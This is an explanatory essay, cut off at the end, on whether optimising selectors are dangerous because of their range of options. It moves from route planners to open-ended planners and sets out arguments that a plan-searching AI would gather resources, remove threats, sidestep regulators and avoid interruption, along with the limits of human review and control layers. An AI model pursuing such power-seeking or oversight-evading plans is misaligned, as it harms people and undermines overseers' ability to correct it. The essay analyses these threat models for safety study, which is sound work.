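# Does the danger of a system that picks the best option lie in the range of options it may pick from?

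## What it means to blame the range of options

Many AI systems generate candidate outputs, score each one, and return the one with the best score. Navigation apps pick routes this way, and chess programs pick moves. Such a system is called a selector here, its score is the criterion, and everything it could in principle return is its candidate space. A navigation app poses little danger, but some people who study the risks of AI expect that a selector of the same design would be extremely dangerous if it chose among every plan that anyone could write down. One possible reason for the difference is the candidate space.

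In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the comparison down as a few lines of code. He was arguing by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, later made the exchange public. Karnofsky called his imagined system the "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. It runs in four steps:

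1. A function turns the user's request into a score, so that any outcome gets a number.
2. The program takes an action from a variable named `$all_possible_actions`, and a prediction function computes what would happen if someone carried that action out, given a fixed body of data.
3. The program scores the predicted outcome. If the score beats the best so far, this action becomes the leader. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the actions run out.
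4. The program reports the leader to the user, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In symbols, the program returns the action *a* in *A* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *A* is the set of actions, *D* the data, *f* the predictor and *U* the score.

Karnofsky thought that only the predictor would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. Tallinn named the predictor, and much of their later correspondence is about whether it could have side effects. They paid far less attention to the set of actions, which Karnofsky described in half a sentence as fixed, like the data. But a fixed set can contain any action. Google Maps and the AGI version run the same loop over different contents of `$all_possible_actions`. For Google Maps, the set contains drives between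 two points. For the AGI version, Karnofsky's example of a request was to become powerful, and the actions relevant to that request include most of what people do to one another.

### Why a route planner seems safe

Karnofsky's own explanation was that the planner only displays its answer. Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which he thought was nearly always possible. A user who dislikes the route can then change a setting and get another.

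Karnofsky conflated this explanation with a different one, that the planner wants nothing. Google Maps has no overarching aim that misleading a driver would serve, so it has no reason to trick anyone. It may misread a request and rank the wrong route first, but only by mistake. Karnofsky's claim that such a system would be safe applied only to users with good intentions who accept checks on themselves. He told Tallinn that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous damage with it.

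Both explanations have met serious objections. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best data packets to send to the internet, and sending them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that displaying a plan would protect even a careful user. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) argues that the top plan for a large goal would look like a list of errands, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, and would not say "kill all humans". Few people could judge such a list the way a driver can judge a route on a map. The user would depend on the machine's summary to learn the errands' combined effect, so safety would depend almost entirely on the standard for a good summary.

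Armstrong also answered the point about wanting. He wrote that the system may have no preferences, but its plans will favour using the system again in particular ways, because a plan that uses a very capable AI tends to score better than one that does not. On this view, the problem comes from which plans score well, and can arise without anyone giving the system desires. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise argues that the hard part is choosing plans, whether or not an agent acts on them.

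Karnofsky came to put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled thinking that it might explain why so few experts worried about AI, and said he had changed his view. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives technical reasons among others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he doubted whether anyone could build such a tool, which leaves open how safe it would be.

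The remaining explanation for a route planner's safety is that every option it has is a drive along a road. This explanation needs no claim about display or desire. Tallinn came close to it in an email of 26 May 2011. He wrote that either the Google Maps AGI is safe because it falls well below human level in some crucial respect, or it is an oracle (an AI system designed only to answer questions) that *seems* safe because people picture it working in a narrow domain.

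The claim to test is that a route planner is harmless because nothing in its candidate space can do much harm. On this view, an open-ended planner, a selector whose candidates are plans using any means available in the real world, is dangerous because its candidate space is full of plans that can do serious harm. Two predictions follow from this claim but not from the rival explanations. If the route planner were connected to a driverless car, so that the machine acted on its own answer, it should stay about as safe as before. If it still only displayed its answer and still had no desires, but chose from all possible actions instead of routes, it should become dangerous.

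### Three things "broad" can mean

People who say that one system chooses from a broader range than another may mean several things at once. The simplest is that it has more candidates to choose from. For example, in a town laid out as a square grid, twenty blocks by twenty, there are about 138 billion ways to drive from one corner to the opposite one without ever turning back. All of them are drives across town, and the worst does no more harm than wasting some petrol.

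A range can also be broad because its members have wide reach, where reach means what can change in the world if someone carries out a candidate or believes it. A list with only two entries, launch the missiles or do not, has more reach than all 138 billion drives. Tallinn's data packets are a less obvious case. They are strings of bytes in a known format, and a programmer could write a loop that lists them, but their effects depend on every machine that receives them.

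A designer may also be unable to survey the whole range of options. A domain is rich in this sense if it is too large and irregular for people to search fully and its known rules don't let them put limits on what can happen in it. Chess on paper is too large to search fully, but it fails the second condition because we know from the rules that no series of legal moves can bribe the opponent. A game between two people in a room meets that condition. Arbital, a wiki about making advanced AI do what people intend, lists candy, drugs, talking to the referee and quickly rearranging the board as ways to win such a game.

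How rich a range of options is depends on who is surveying it. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that anything physical is normally rich, because real things interact with so many other real things. The page allows that some of these interactions are of no use to anyone. A pebble thrown on Earth tugs at the Moon, but it is hard to see how any machine could make use of that. The page's working rule is to assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence will find strategies people cannot foresee, unless its options are as simple as those of a machine that only reports what is provable from standard axioms. The page does not derive this figure, which is better read as a recommendation about how cautious designers should be.

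The three properties often occur together, as they do in an open-ended planner, which is why one word covers them. But shortening a list does not necessarily reduce its reach, and a designer who can describe the format of every candidate may still not know what the candidates do.

### A fourth way to the airport

Suppose a planner must choose among three routes to an airport and scores each one as minus its travel time in minutes. People also care about other things, such as noise and danger to others. A route's true value is its score minus these other harms, converted to minutes. Now suppose the planner gets a fourth option, driving at speed down a crowded pedestrian street.

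| Option | Minutes | Score | Harm the score leaves out | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 38 | −38 | 3 | −41 |
| Ring road | 42 | −42 | 1 | −43 |
| Town centre | 51 | −51 | 6 | −57 |
| Pedestrian street | 26 | −26 | 500 | −526 |

With three options, the planner picks the motorway, which is actually the best choice. The criterion already ignores noise and risk, but the error is small and does no damage. When the pedestrian street is added as a fourth option, the planner picks it. The best score rises from −38 to −26, but the true value of the chosen option falls from −41 to −526.

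Adding options can never lower the best available score. Let *A* be a set of options and *B* a larger set that contains all of *A*. Whatever scores best in *A* is also in *B*, so the best score in *B* is at least as high. But the true value of the top-scoring option can fall, because a new option that scores best may have any true value. If the criterion ranks every option exactly as true value does, the same proof applies to true value, so adding options cannot lower that either.

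A wide range of options is therefore not enough to cause harm. The candidate space must contain a bad option, the criterion must rate it above the good ones, and the search must find it. Real programs rarely score everything. They score only the examined candidates, the part of the candidate space that they generate. If the planner never generates the pedestrian street, it still returns the motorway. In practice, a larger space can even lead to a lower-scoring answer if the search has too little time to cover it well. The proof is about the best score available in the space, which a weak search may miss.

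Removing options can never raise the best available score. This is the drawback of what may be called a domain restriction, a limit that designers set on which candidates a selector may return or consider. In the example, a ban on pedestrian streets is clearly worthwhile, because it makes the trip 12 minutes slower but improves the true value by 485. A cruder ban that left only the town centre would also keep the pedestrians safe, but it would rule out the motorway, and the true value would be −57 instead of −41. Those 16 minutes are a capability cost, which is useful performance lost to the restriction.

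Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the general pattern using two sets of policies, a narrow one available early and a wider one available later. Zero is the value of not running the AI at all. Things go wrong when the policy that scores best in the narrow set has a true value above zero, but the policy that scores best in the wide set, by the same criterion, has a true value below zero. In the page's example, an AI scores outcomes by the number of smiles. While its options are limited, it gets smiles by doing its job well and pleasing people. With more options, it can administer heroin or stretch faces with steel fingers. Nobody has to add those options by hand, since a system that gets better at inventing policies widens its own range. The page separately lists the case where a system deliberately behaves well until nobody can stop it, which concerns the system's goals rather than its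 range of options.

How much harm each kind of breadth adds depends on the size of the criterion's errors. Arbital argues that picking the highest score also selects for options that the score overrates most, and that a wider range makes this worse. Suppose many routes are equally good and the planner misjudges each by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute. The planner then picks the route with the most flattering error, which averages about 0.85 minutes with three routes and 3.2 with a thousand. Having more options adds rather little harm by itself here, though it would add more if large errors were common. The pedestrian street did its damage as a single added option because its reach allowed an error of 500.

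Adding a heavy penalty for pedestrian streets repairs the criterion only until the next bad option turns up, perhaps a dash over a closed level crossing. *Context disaster* argues that such repairs tend to fail systematically. The highest values of a function often lie at the extremes of the space, and a designer who patches the extremes visible in a narrow space will miss others that exist only in a wider one. In a narrow space, an uncorrected flaw may be quite tolerable. For example, a route planner's criterion may leave out the effect of its own advice, and the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that sending many drivers down the same route can congest it.

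### Limits on output and limits on the system

Designers can narrow the range of options in two places in Karnofsky's loop. They can restrict the set of actions, or they can restrict the data and the predictor so that the program cannot work out what most actions would do. The difference is hard to see in a route planner because it has both limits. It can return only routes, and it has information only about roads and traffic.

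A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed a strong version of the limit on knowledge, a "Math Oracle". The system would receive only some axioms, a statement to prove or refute, a description of an idealised computer, and its own source code. The operators would restore it to its starting state after each problem. The commenter argued that the system could not work out from these inputs what the outside world is like, however intelligent it was. Another commenter replied that its usefulness would depend on what its makers let it know. It could solve engineering problems if it knew physics, but it could become very dangerous if it knew enough about the Earth and about people. If that is right, safety and usefulness both depend on what the system knows, and this kind of limit could make it much less capable.

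Limiting the range of options may also be hard. A comment under *Bounded AI might be viable* says an AI would ideally reason very well in a narrow domain and poorly about things like taking over the world, but that nobody seems to know how to build one like that. A reply under *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* says it is similarly hard to keep a system's optimising inside a domain as closed off as chess.

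Limits on output are easier to build, and software engineers already use them. Brooker (2026) recommends putting AI agents in a "box", a strict layer of control outside the agent that fixes which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The box doesn't change what the agent knows or how it reasons. He thinks careful prompting improves the results but cannot make an agent safe, because people build agents precisely for their flexibility and creativity.

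A limit on a system's outputs is only as good as its designer's understanding of what the permitted outputs can do. Suppose a system is allowed to return only a paragraph of text. If it knows a lot about its readers and its criterion concerns what happens in the world afterwards, the best-scoring paragraph is the one that leads readers to act in the way that best meets that criterion, whether or not the paragraph is true. A system with the same limit but no information about its readers could not pick a paragraph for its effect on them.

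## Route planners: every option is a drive along mapped roads

A route planner's map is a graph, a set of junctions joined by road segments. Each segment has a number, usually the expected minutes of driving. A route is a list of segments, each starting where the last one ended, and its score is minus the sum of their numbers. The program can only output routes of this kind, so its output can't be a plan to take the train or to persuade the council to move the station.

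### Finding the best route without checking them all

Karnofsky's imagined program scored every possible action. For a real route planner, checking every route would take too long, and it isn't necessary. A standard method called A* (pronounced "A star") builds routes outward from the start, one segment at a time. It chooses which route to extend next using a rough minimum for the travel time left to the destination.

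Suppose a map has six junctions: home, the station, A, B, C and D. Every road is one-way. The drive from home takes 4 minutes to A, 4 to B and 3 to C. The road from A to D takes 4 minutes, and the road from C to D takes 9. The last stretch to the station takes 3 minutes from D or 9 from B. The three possible routes take 11 minutes (through A and D), 13 (through B) and 15 (through C and D).

For each junction, A* also needs a number that never exceeds the true time remaining. The straight-line distance to the station, divided by the highest speed on any road, will do, because no car can beat it. Suppose these minimums are 5 minutes from A, 4 from B, 9 from C and 2 from D. The program keeps a waiting list of the junctions it has reached, each with an estimated total

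*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the driving time so far and *h* is the minimum remaining. At each step it takes the junction with the lowest total off the list and follows the roads that lead out of it.

| Step | Junction taken | Waiting list afterwards, with estimated totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | B 8, A 9, C 12 |
| 2 | B | A 9, C 12, station 13 |
| 3 | A | D 10, C 12, station 13 |
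| 4 | D | station 11, C 12 |
| 5 | Station | search ends |

The program first reaches the station at step 2, by the 13-minute route, but it can't stop there because a route through A, which is 9 minutes away, might be faster. It stops when the station has the lowest total. At that point the station's total is 11 minutes and C's is 12. Every route through C takes at least 12 minutes, so the 11-minute route is the best, and the program never has to check the road out of C.

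On a large map even this can be too slow. Weighted A* multiplies *h* by a number *w* greater than 1, which favours junctions close to the destination and usually finishes the search sooner. With *w* = 2, the totals after the first step are 12 for B, 14 for A and 21 for C. Following the road from B adds the station to the list at 13, now the lowest total, so the search ends with the 13-minute route and never finds the faster one.

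However, weighted A* never returns a route that takes more than *w* times as long as the fastest one, a limit of 22 minutes in the example. Until the search ends, some junction *n* on the fastest route is on the waiting list with the correct time so far, *g*(*n*). The search ends only when its answer takes no longer than *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*). That is at most *w* × (*g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)), and *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*) is no more than the time of the fastest route.

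The route a planner returns depends on its search method as well as its criterion, even if it can score any single route exactly. Commercial services don't reveal their algorithms, but their routes differ. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) requested routes for the same trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and found that the routes overlapped by 76% on average.

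Roads are also an unusually easy case, because the straight-line distance between two places is easy to compute and gives a good minimum for the length of any route between them. Nobody has an equally good minimum for the number of moves needed to solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube, which is why the shortest solutions are so hard to find.

### Very many routes, all of them drives

The earlier count of 138 billion routes across a town of twenty blocks by twenty left out any route that turns back. If drivers may turn back but never pass the same junction twice, even a much smaller town has far more routes than that. Entry *A007764* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the number of such routes between opposite corners of a square grid.

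| Blocks | Junctions | Routes that never turn back | All routes | Longest route, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 by 4 | 25 | 70 | 8,512 | 24 |
| 10 by 10 | 121 | 184,756 | about 1.57 × 10²⁴ | 120 |

A computer that scored a billion routes a second would need about 50 million years to score every route counted in the last row. A*, using the straight-line distance to the destination as the minimum distance left to drive, follows the roads out of each junction at most once, so it finishes in at most 121 steps.

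The number of possible routes is enormous, but a designer can tell from the format alone that each one is a drive along mapped roads. The worst route on the 10 by 10 grid passes every junction in town and covers 120 blocks instead of 20, which wastes the driver's time.

The task of getting somewhere doesn't by itself limit a system to driving along mapped roads. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a hypothetical robotic driver that runs a hedge fund instead of steering, and uses the profits to hire a human to drive the car. This would count as a solution if the only criterion were that the car arrives. The page calls driving a real car a *realistic* domain, because deer run into the road, tyres burst and the sensors are imperfect. But an ordinary robotic driver responds to these problems by steering, accelerating and braking. It enters the *real-world* domain only when it can use any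 means that work.

A messy environment therefore doesn't by itself give a system more kinds of option. It does make the options harder to evaluate, and most of the trouble that route planners cause comes from that difficulty.

### When the map is wrong

The proof for A* shows that it finds the route with the shortest total time according to the map. Suppose a flood has destroyed the bridge between B and the station, but the map still lists the road with an outdated time of 5 minutes. The route through B now adds up to 9 minutes, so A* returns it.

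An error that makes a route look worse than it is does much less harm. If the map wrongly gave the road from home to A as 10 minutes instead of 4, the planner would return the route through B, where the bridge is intact, and the driver would lose 2 minutes. The planner favours routes that look better on the map than they are, so dangerous mistakes in a map can attract traffic even when they are rare.

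In November 2023, Google Maps offered people driving home from Las Vegas a shortcut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned drivers about the app again in the summer of 2026 (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). In May 2026, some apps started showing routes across the Gordie Howe International Bridge between Detroit and Canada before it opened (CBS News, *Don't follow GPS route across the Gordie Howe Bridge yet*).

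Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, searched English-language news published since 2010 for serious incidents involving navigation devices. They found 158, in which 52 people died. For 120 incidents they could identify what had gone wrong with the technology:

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road, such as its surface, width or clearance height | 64 |
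| Unclear spoken or visual instructions | 18 |
| Wrong or poorly explained route preference | 18 |
| Wrong destination | 15 |
| Missing or wrong roads and other map objects | 5 |

In most of these cases the road existed, but the map lacked some fact that mattered for driving on it, so trucks hit low bridges and ordinary cars got stuck on unpaved tracks. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which included a road that was rarely maintained. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A route planner can only output a list of mapped road segments, but a particular car may not be able to drive along them.

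We can't tell from the study how often this happens, because newspapers tend to cover fatal accidents more than others and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. The route was also not always to blame for the deaths. Distraction contributed to 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a non-essential feature of the device.

The study casts some doubt on Karnofsky's view that displaying a route makes it safe. Among the incidents where the reports showed whether the people involved were local, 78% involved people from outside the area. A local driver can look at a route and see that it crosses a swamp. One visitor who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and had assumed the road was fine.

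### People who never asked for directions

Even with a perfect map, a route planner can still harm other people, because its criterion is usually only the driver's own time. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists other harms from such diversions, including noise, pollution, worn-out roads, danger outside schools and traffic jams that block the way to hospitals. In unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer in San Francisco, makes a similar complaint about residential streets.

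It's less clear that navigation apps make residential streets worse overall. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. As the share of drivers following the apps rose from zero to 100%, traffic moved towards highways and other main roads. In Florence, those roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

*Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting some of the cars lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas. The result comes from a single run, in a village chosen because it has several parallel streets. Both studies are simulations, and the average can improve even if residents of one street in Leonia have a very bad year. Still, they suggest that the well-known cases are a poor guide to the typical effect.

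### When everyone gets the same advice

A route planner can give each driver good advice and still produce a bad result for drivers as a whole. Suppose 100 drivers can take either a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a country lane, which takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every car on it. The lane is faster whenever fewer than 100 cars use it. If the planner keeps sending each driver the faster way, all 100 end up in the lane and the trip takes 30 minutes. If only 50 took the lane, they would arrive in 20 minutes, and the average for all 100 drivers would be 25. This calculation leaves out the effect on people who live on the lane.

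Cornacchia and colleagues found a milder version of this in their simulations. When every driver followed the apps, the number of different road segments in use fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and the service. The effect on emissions in heavy traffic varied. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut carbon dioxide by about a fifth at full adoption. With Google Maps in Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers used it, and at full adoption they were 2.2% higher than with no app. TomTom's eco-routing service, which takes fuel into account, showed much the same pattern as the others. Adding a missing factor to each trip's score isn't enough if that factor depends on what all the other drivers are doing.

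Google tested a remedy in ten American cities for six months, according to iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden*, and the study appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. Researchers picked about a hundred congested stretches of road in each city and changed the algorithm to make some roads less attractive, alternating days with the change and days without it. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different route, and unwire.hk puts the average delay for those drivers at about 30 seconds. Average speeds on the congested stretches rose by about 2%, and by 4.6% in Los Angeles. The gains were modest, but the experiment removed no routes from the candidate space and changed only how the algorithm scored them, so at least some of this harm comes from the criterion. Google Research says that navigation products do not yet optimise routes for the whole road system.

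Map errors and heavy traffic can also combine. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed, and sent its traffic down a single-track road instead. Cars, campervans and a large bus came face to face with no room to pass, and a drive of about ten minutes took up to 45, according to the Serbian outlet Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*. A single driver with the same wrong map would have had a slow but uneventful trip.

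### How bad the worst route could be

To separate the range of options from the criterion, suppose a route planner used the worst possible criterion and picked the most harmful drive between two points. It would send people over broken bridges, along desert tracks in August and the wrong way up motorway exits, and people would die. But only one vehicle follows each route, so the direct victims would be the people inside it and those it could hit or block. A list of road segments can't be a weapon design or stop anyone from deleting the app. We can say this without examining the routes because we know roughly what a vehicle on a road can do.

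This limit applies to a single route, but a popular service gives out many routes. Google Maps has more than two billion users a month, according to unwire.hk, so small harms can add up to large ones. A malicious planner that controlled most of a city's traffic might block the roads to hospitals or send an evacuation towards a fire. That would be a disaster for the city, but people elsewhere could still respond and switch the planner off.

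Ordinary mistakes can be corrected, but often slowly. Google removed the false closure on the A9. In Pittsburgh, Apple Maps and a state-run website kept directing drivers onto a closed street after officials had reported the error, and a resident counted about 40 cars every 15 minutes (WPXI, *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street*, 2026). A Michigan homeowner could not stop apps from sending drivers across his front lawn (Kast and Oldani, *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*, 2026).

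On this evidence, the harm from any one route is limited, mainly because the planner can choose only from drives along mapped roads. The harm that planners actually cause depends much less on this narrow range of options than on bad data, what the score leaves out and how many people follow the advice.

Connecting the planner to a driverless car would remove a check, since a human driver can see the water and stop. Drivers who stop in time rarely make the news, so it's hard to know how many accidents that check prevents. A driverless version might well have more accidents, but the worst route the planner could pick would be the same.

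### Map apps that run errands

Google Maps now does more than plan routes. In March 2026 Google added Ask Maps, a chatbot built on its Gemini models. According to Google's *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, the chatbot can suggest places to meet and let users book restaurant tables.

Google added food ordering to Ask Maps in August. Ask Maps looks for restaurants along the user's route and puts the dish in an online cart, and the user then reviews and completes the order (Daniel, 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*). It also compares hotel prices, but users click through to a partner's website to book, according to Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels*.

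According to Google's *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep*, an update on 16 November also lets the chatbot build itineraries for trips lasting several days, find appointments online and phone local businesses for the user. The appointment feature covers beauty, pet care, and car and home repairs, and is launching first in the United States. Google's announcement describes finding open slots, while Engadget's *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (2026) says that the chatbot books them too. In July 2025 Google was already rolling out a similar search feature that phones several businesses to ask about prices.

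These additions introduce a different kind of option. A program can check each segment of a route against a map, but no similar check can show in advance that a phone call to someone who may never have opened the app will do no harm. Google now has to set the limits through permissions, such as which businesses the chatbot may call and what it may ask for.

Users also have less chance to step in. They can inspect a food order before it goes through, but Ask Maps may already have called businesses by the time users see a list of open slots. Businesses can switch off automated calls from Google in their settings. But Search Engine Journal's *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* points out that Google didn't say in its announcement whether calls from Ask Maps follow that setting, or how the chatbot chooses which businesses to call.

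Route planners are also becoming less limited in the information they can use. Users can give Ask Maps access to their Gmail so that its suggestions account for flights and reservations, though this is off by default.

The app's range of options is still much narrower than a hedge fund's. The chatbot handles a short list of errands, and the route search can work as it did before. But the app can now meet some requests without any driving. If someone is running late for a haircut, a route planner can only look for a faster road, while an assistant that can phone the salon could ask for a later appointment.

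## Open-ended plans: asking for a way to cure cancer

An assistant that can phone a salon has a few more kinds of option than a route planner, but an open-ended planner can choose from every kind. Asked for a way to cure cancer, it might return a molecule, a research programme, a fundraising scheme, a way around the regulators, or instructions for building another machine. If the danger lies in the range of options, this planner should be dangerous even if it has no goals and only displays its answer. Several people who work on AI risk think it would be, and their argument starts from the plans themselves.

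### The argument from the space of plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a dialogue that Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrased from a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He thinks that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and rely on "consequentialism", by which he means choosing actions for their predicted results (not the ethical theory). He also thinks most ways of acquiring resources would be bad for people. Specifying a process that picks actions by their results takes few bits of information, but specifying everything people value takes a great many, so plans that happen to respect all of those values are rare. Wentworth points out that the problem is already present in the list, before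 any agent has chosen a plan or acted on one.

In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, described the same idea as a random draw. He imagined taking all the plans that can be written in some formal language and drawing one at random from those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, with short plans more likely to be drawn than long ones. One such goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software. Bensinger argued that carrying out the drawn plan would very probably kill everyone. He reasoned that any plan that reaches such a goal has to build up enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things, and that it is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. People are a resource because our bodies, food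 and air are usable matter, and a threat because we might build a rival machine.

Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. For a hard enough goal, only a tiny share of possible plans work.
2. Most plans that work involve gathering resources and power, and removing whatever might get in the way.
3. Most ways of doing that would do people serious harm.
4. A planner that searches for plans that work will return one much like the rest.
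5. People can't reliably spot the harm before they carry the plan out.

The claim that most plans fail is hard to dispute, since most strings of instructions achieve nothing. The other steps in the argument are much more open to question.

### Why a plan to cure cancer might involve seizing power

If a cure needs ten independent things to go right, each with a 97% chance, the whole plan has about a 74% chance of working. Spare laboratories and a bigger budget might raise each chance to 99%, which would raise the plan's chance to 90%. Raising each chance to 99.9%, and the plan's to 99%, may require the planner to make sure that no regulator, rival or voter can interrupt the work. A planner that judges plans only by their chance of success would count each of these changes as an improvement, and would have no basis for distinguishing sensible precautions from a coup.

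The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a related warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) about software that only searches for solutions. A powerful search may find something that meets the formal criterion in a way nobody intended. A sophisticated search also has to manage itself, so it may begin by planning how to get more computing power and avoid interruptions. A participant in an online reading group on the book objected that ordinary solvers are much more transparent. If you pause one halfway, you can work out exactly what it will do next, though you can't predict what it will find. The participant expected agents to emerge only inside opaque methods such as neural networks. This objection is somewhat reassuring about the search process, though less so now that the most capable planners are neural networks. But even a perfectly transparent solver can return an unintended solution.

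The ten-step example also shows where the argument is weak. A clumsy attempt to disable a regulator would probably get the whole programme shut down, so a planner of modest ability may well give a law-abiding plan the highest score. Seizing power raises the chance of a cure only if the attempt is likely to succeed. And a planner that accepts the first plan with a 70% chance of success could return the plain version and stop. One critic of Bensinger made roughly this point. He thought the danger came from an unstated assumption that the AI would maximise its chance of success. If it took the first plan that seemed good enough, we'd have to find out by experiment which sort of plan it tended to find.

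It also isn't obvious what "most plans" means. If plans can be of any length, there are infinitely many of them, and "most" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each one. Under a common rule for favouring short plans, every extra binary digit halves the weight. A takeover plan that takes 20 more digits to write down than a harmless cure then counts for about a millionth as much, so takeover plans of that length outweigh harmless cures only if there are more than a million of them for each harmless cure. There might be, but nobody has counted, and it's hard to see how anyone could. The same critic pointed out that a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world could easily be more complicated than a modest plan that works. Wentworth's point about bits implies that "get resources by any means" takes fewer bits to specify than "get resources in ways people would approve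 of", but not that either takes fewer bits than a plan that needs few resources.

### Real systems do not draw plans at random

Even if nearly all working plans were deadly, that would tell us little about a planner that rarely generates the deadly ones. Every system has a base distribution, the probabilities with which it generates candidates before any selection. A language model's base distribution comes largely from human writing. Asked how to cure cancer, it will usually produce something like a grant application, with compounds to screen and trials to fund. Suppose only one working plan in a million is harmless, but 99 of every 100 plans the model writes are harmless. Anyone who takes its first answer should care about the 99. (Generating many answers and keeping the best changes the odds, by an amount that depends on how many there are and how they are scored.)

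Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection: developers sample from systems that generate plans, not from the plans themselves. People on MIRI's side reply that the same facts about the world shape those systems too. If taking control makes success more likely, training that rewards success will tend to find systems that generate plans for taking control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, placed the danger in the facts about which actions lead to which results. On his view, any strong enough search will run into those facts, however it works internally.

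Bensinger's own answer was to argue that current methods were on track to produce systems whose output was closer to a random successful plan than to anything a civilisation of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would write. In his view, human plans are mostly tolerable to humans because of a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, which developers are not building. Training on human text doesn't necessarily supply that machinery either. Just as a system can predict clouds without being a cloud, it may predict people by a process quite unlike human thought.

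The random draw seems a poor description of what language models usually write when someone asks for a plan. Their imitation of people may be shallow, but people would carry out the plan as written, and it mostly resembles plans that people have written before. Bensinger's answer is stronger for a system that developers have trained hard on results, because each round of such training reduces the influence of human writing on what the system produces. It is also stronger for goals that nobody has ever reached, because there is no successful human plan to copy. He said it wasn't obvious to him whether systems like GPT could get as far as whole-brain emulation. The disagreement is therefore about how far training has to move a system away from human plans before it can find a cure, which we can't determine by counting the possible plans.

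### Reading the plan before using it

The obvious precaution is to read each plan and reject the bad ones. In the dialogue, Raemon raises this on behalf of an optimistic researcher and gives two objections. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, which was also Armstrong's worry about his list of innocent-looking errands. And if good plans are rare, the researcher will have to read a great many to find one.

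Commenters disagreed about how much it matters that good plans are rare. One argued that anyone who can recognise good plans can also find them, by attaching the test to an optimiser. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if one plan in a hundred is good and 33 bits if one in ten billion is, which didn't look to him like a difference in kind. Another commenter supposed that judging a plan took ten hours. Finding a good plan would then take about six months of full-time work in the first case and around 50 million years in the second. The first commenter answered that nobody would search that way. People could judge which of two plans was better, and developers could train a neural network to imitate their judgement, as researchers had already done to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. The researchers didn't have to wait for a perfect backflip to appear by chance,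 because people could tell which failed attempts came closer.

This works if plans that are nearly good look better than plans that are very bad. But the plans at issue only look good, so the reader's error rate matters more than the reading time. Suppose a check lets through one harmful plan in a million and never rejects a good one. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. But if there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one.

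More checks would help, and nine would be enough to restore the excellent ratio if they failed independently. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent. A plan that gets past the first reader because its harmful step looks like routine procurement will probably get past the second for the same reason. The figure of 10⁵⁰ is only an illustration, and it counts plans as if they were drawn at random. A few careful readers may be enough for a planner that mostly writes grant applications.

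### Plans that contain another planner

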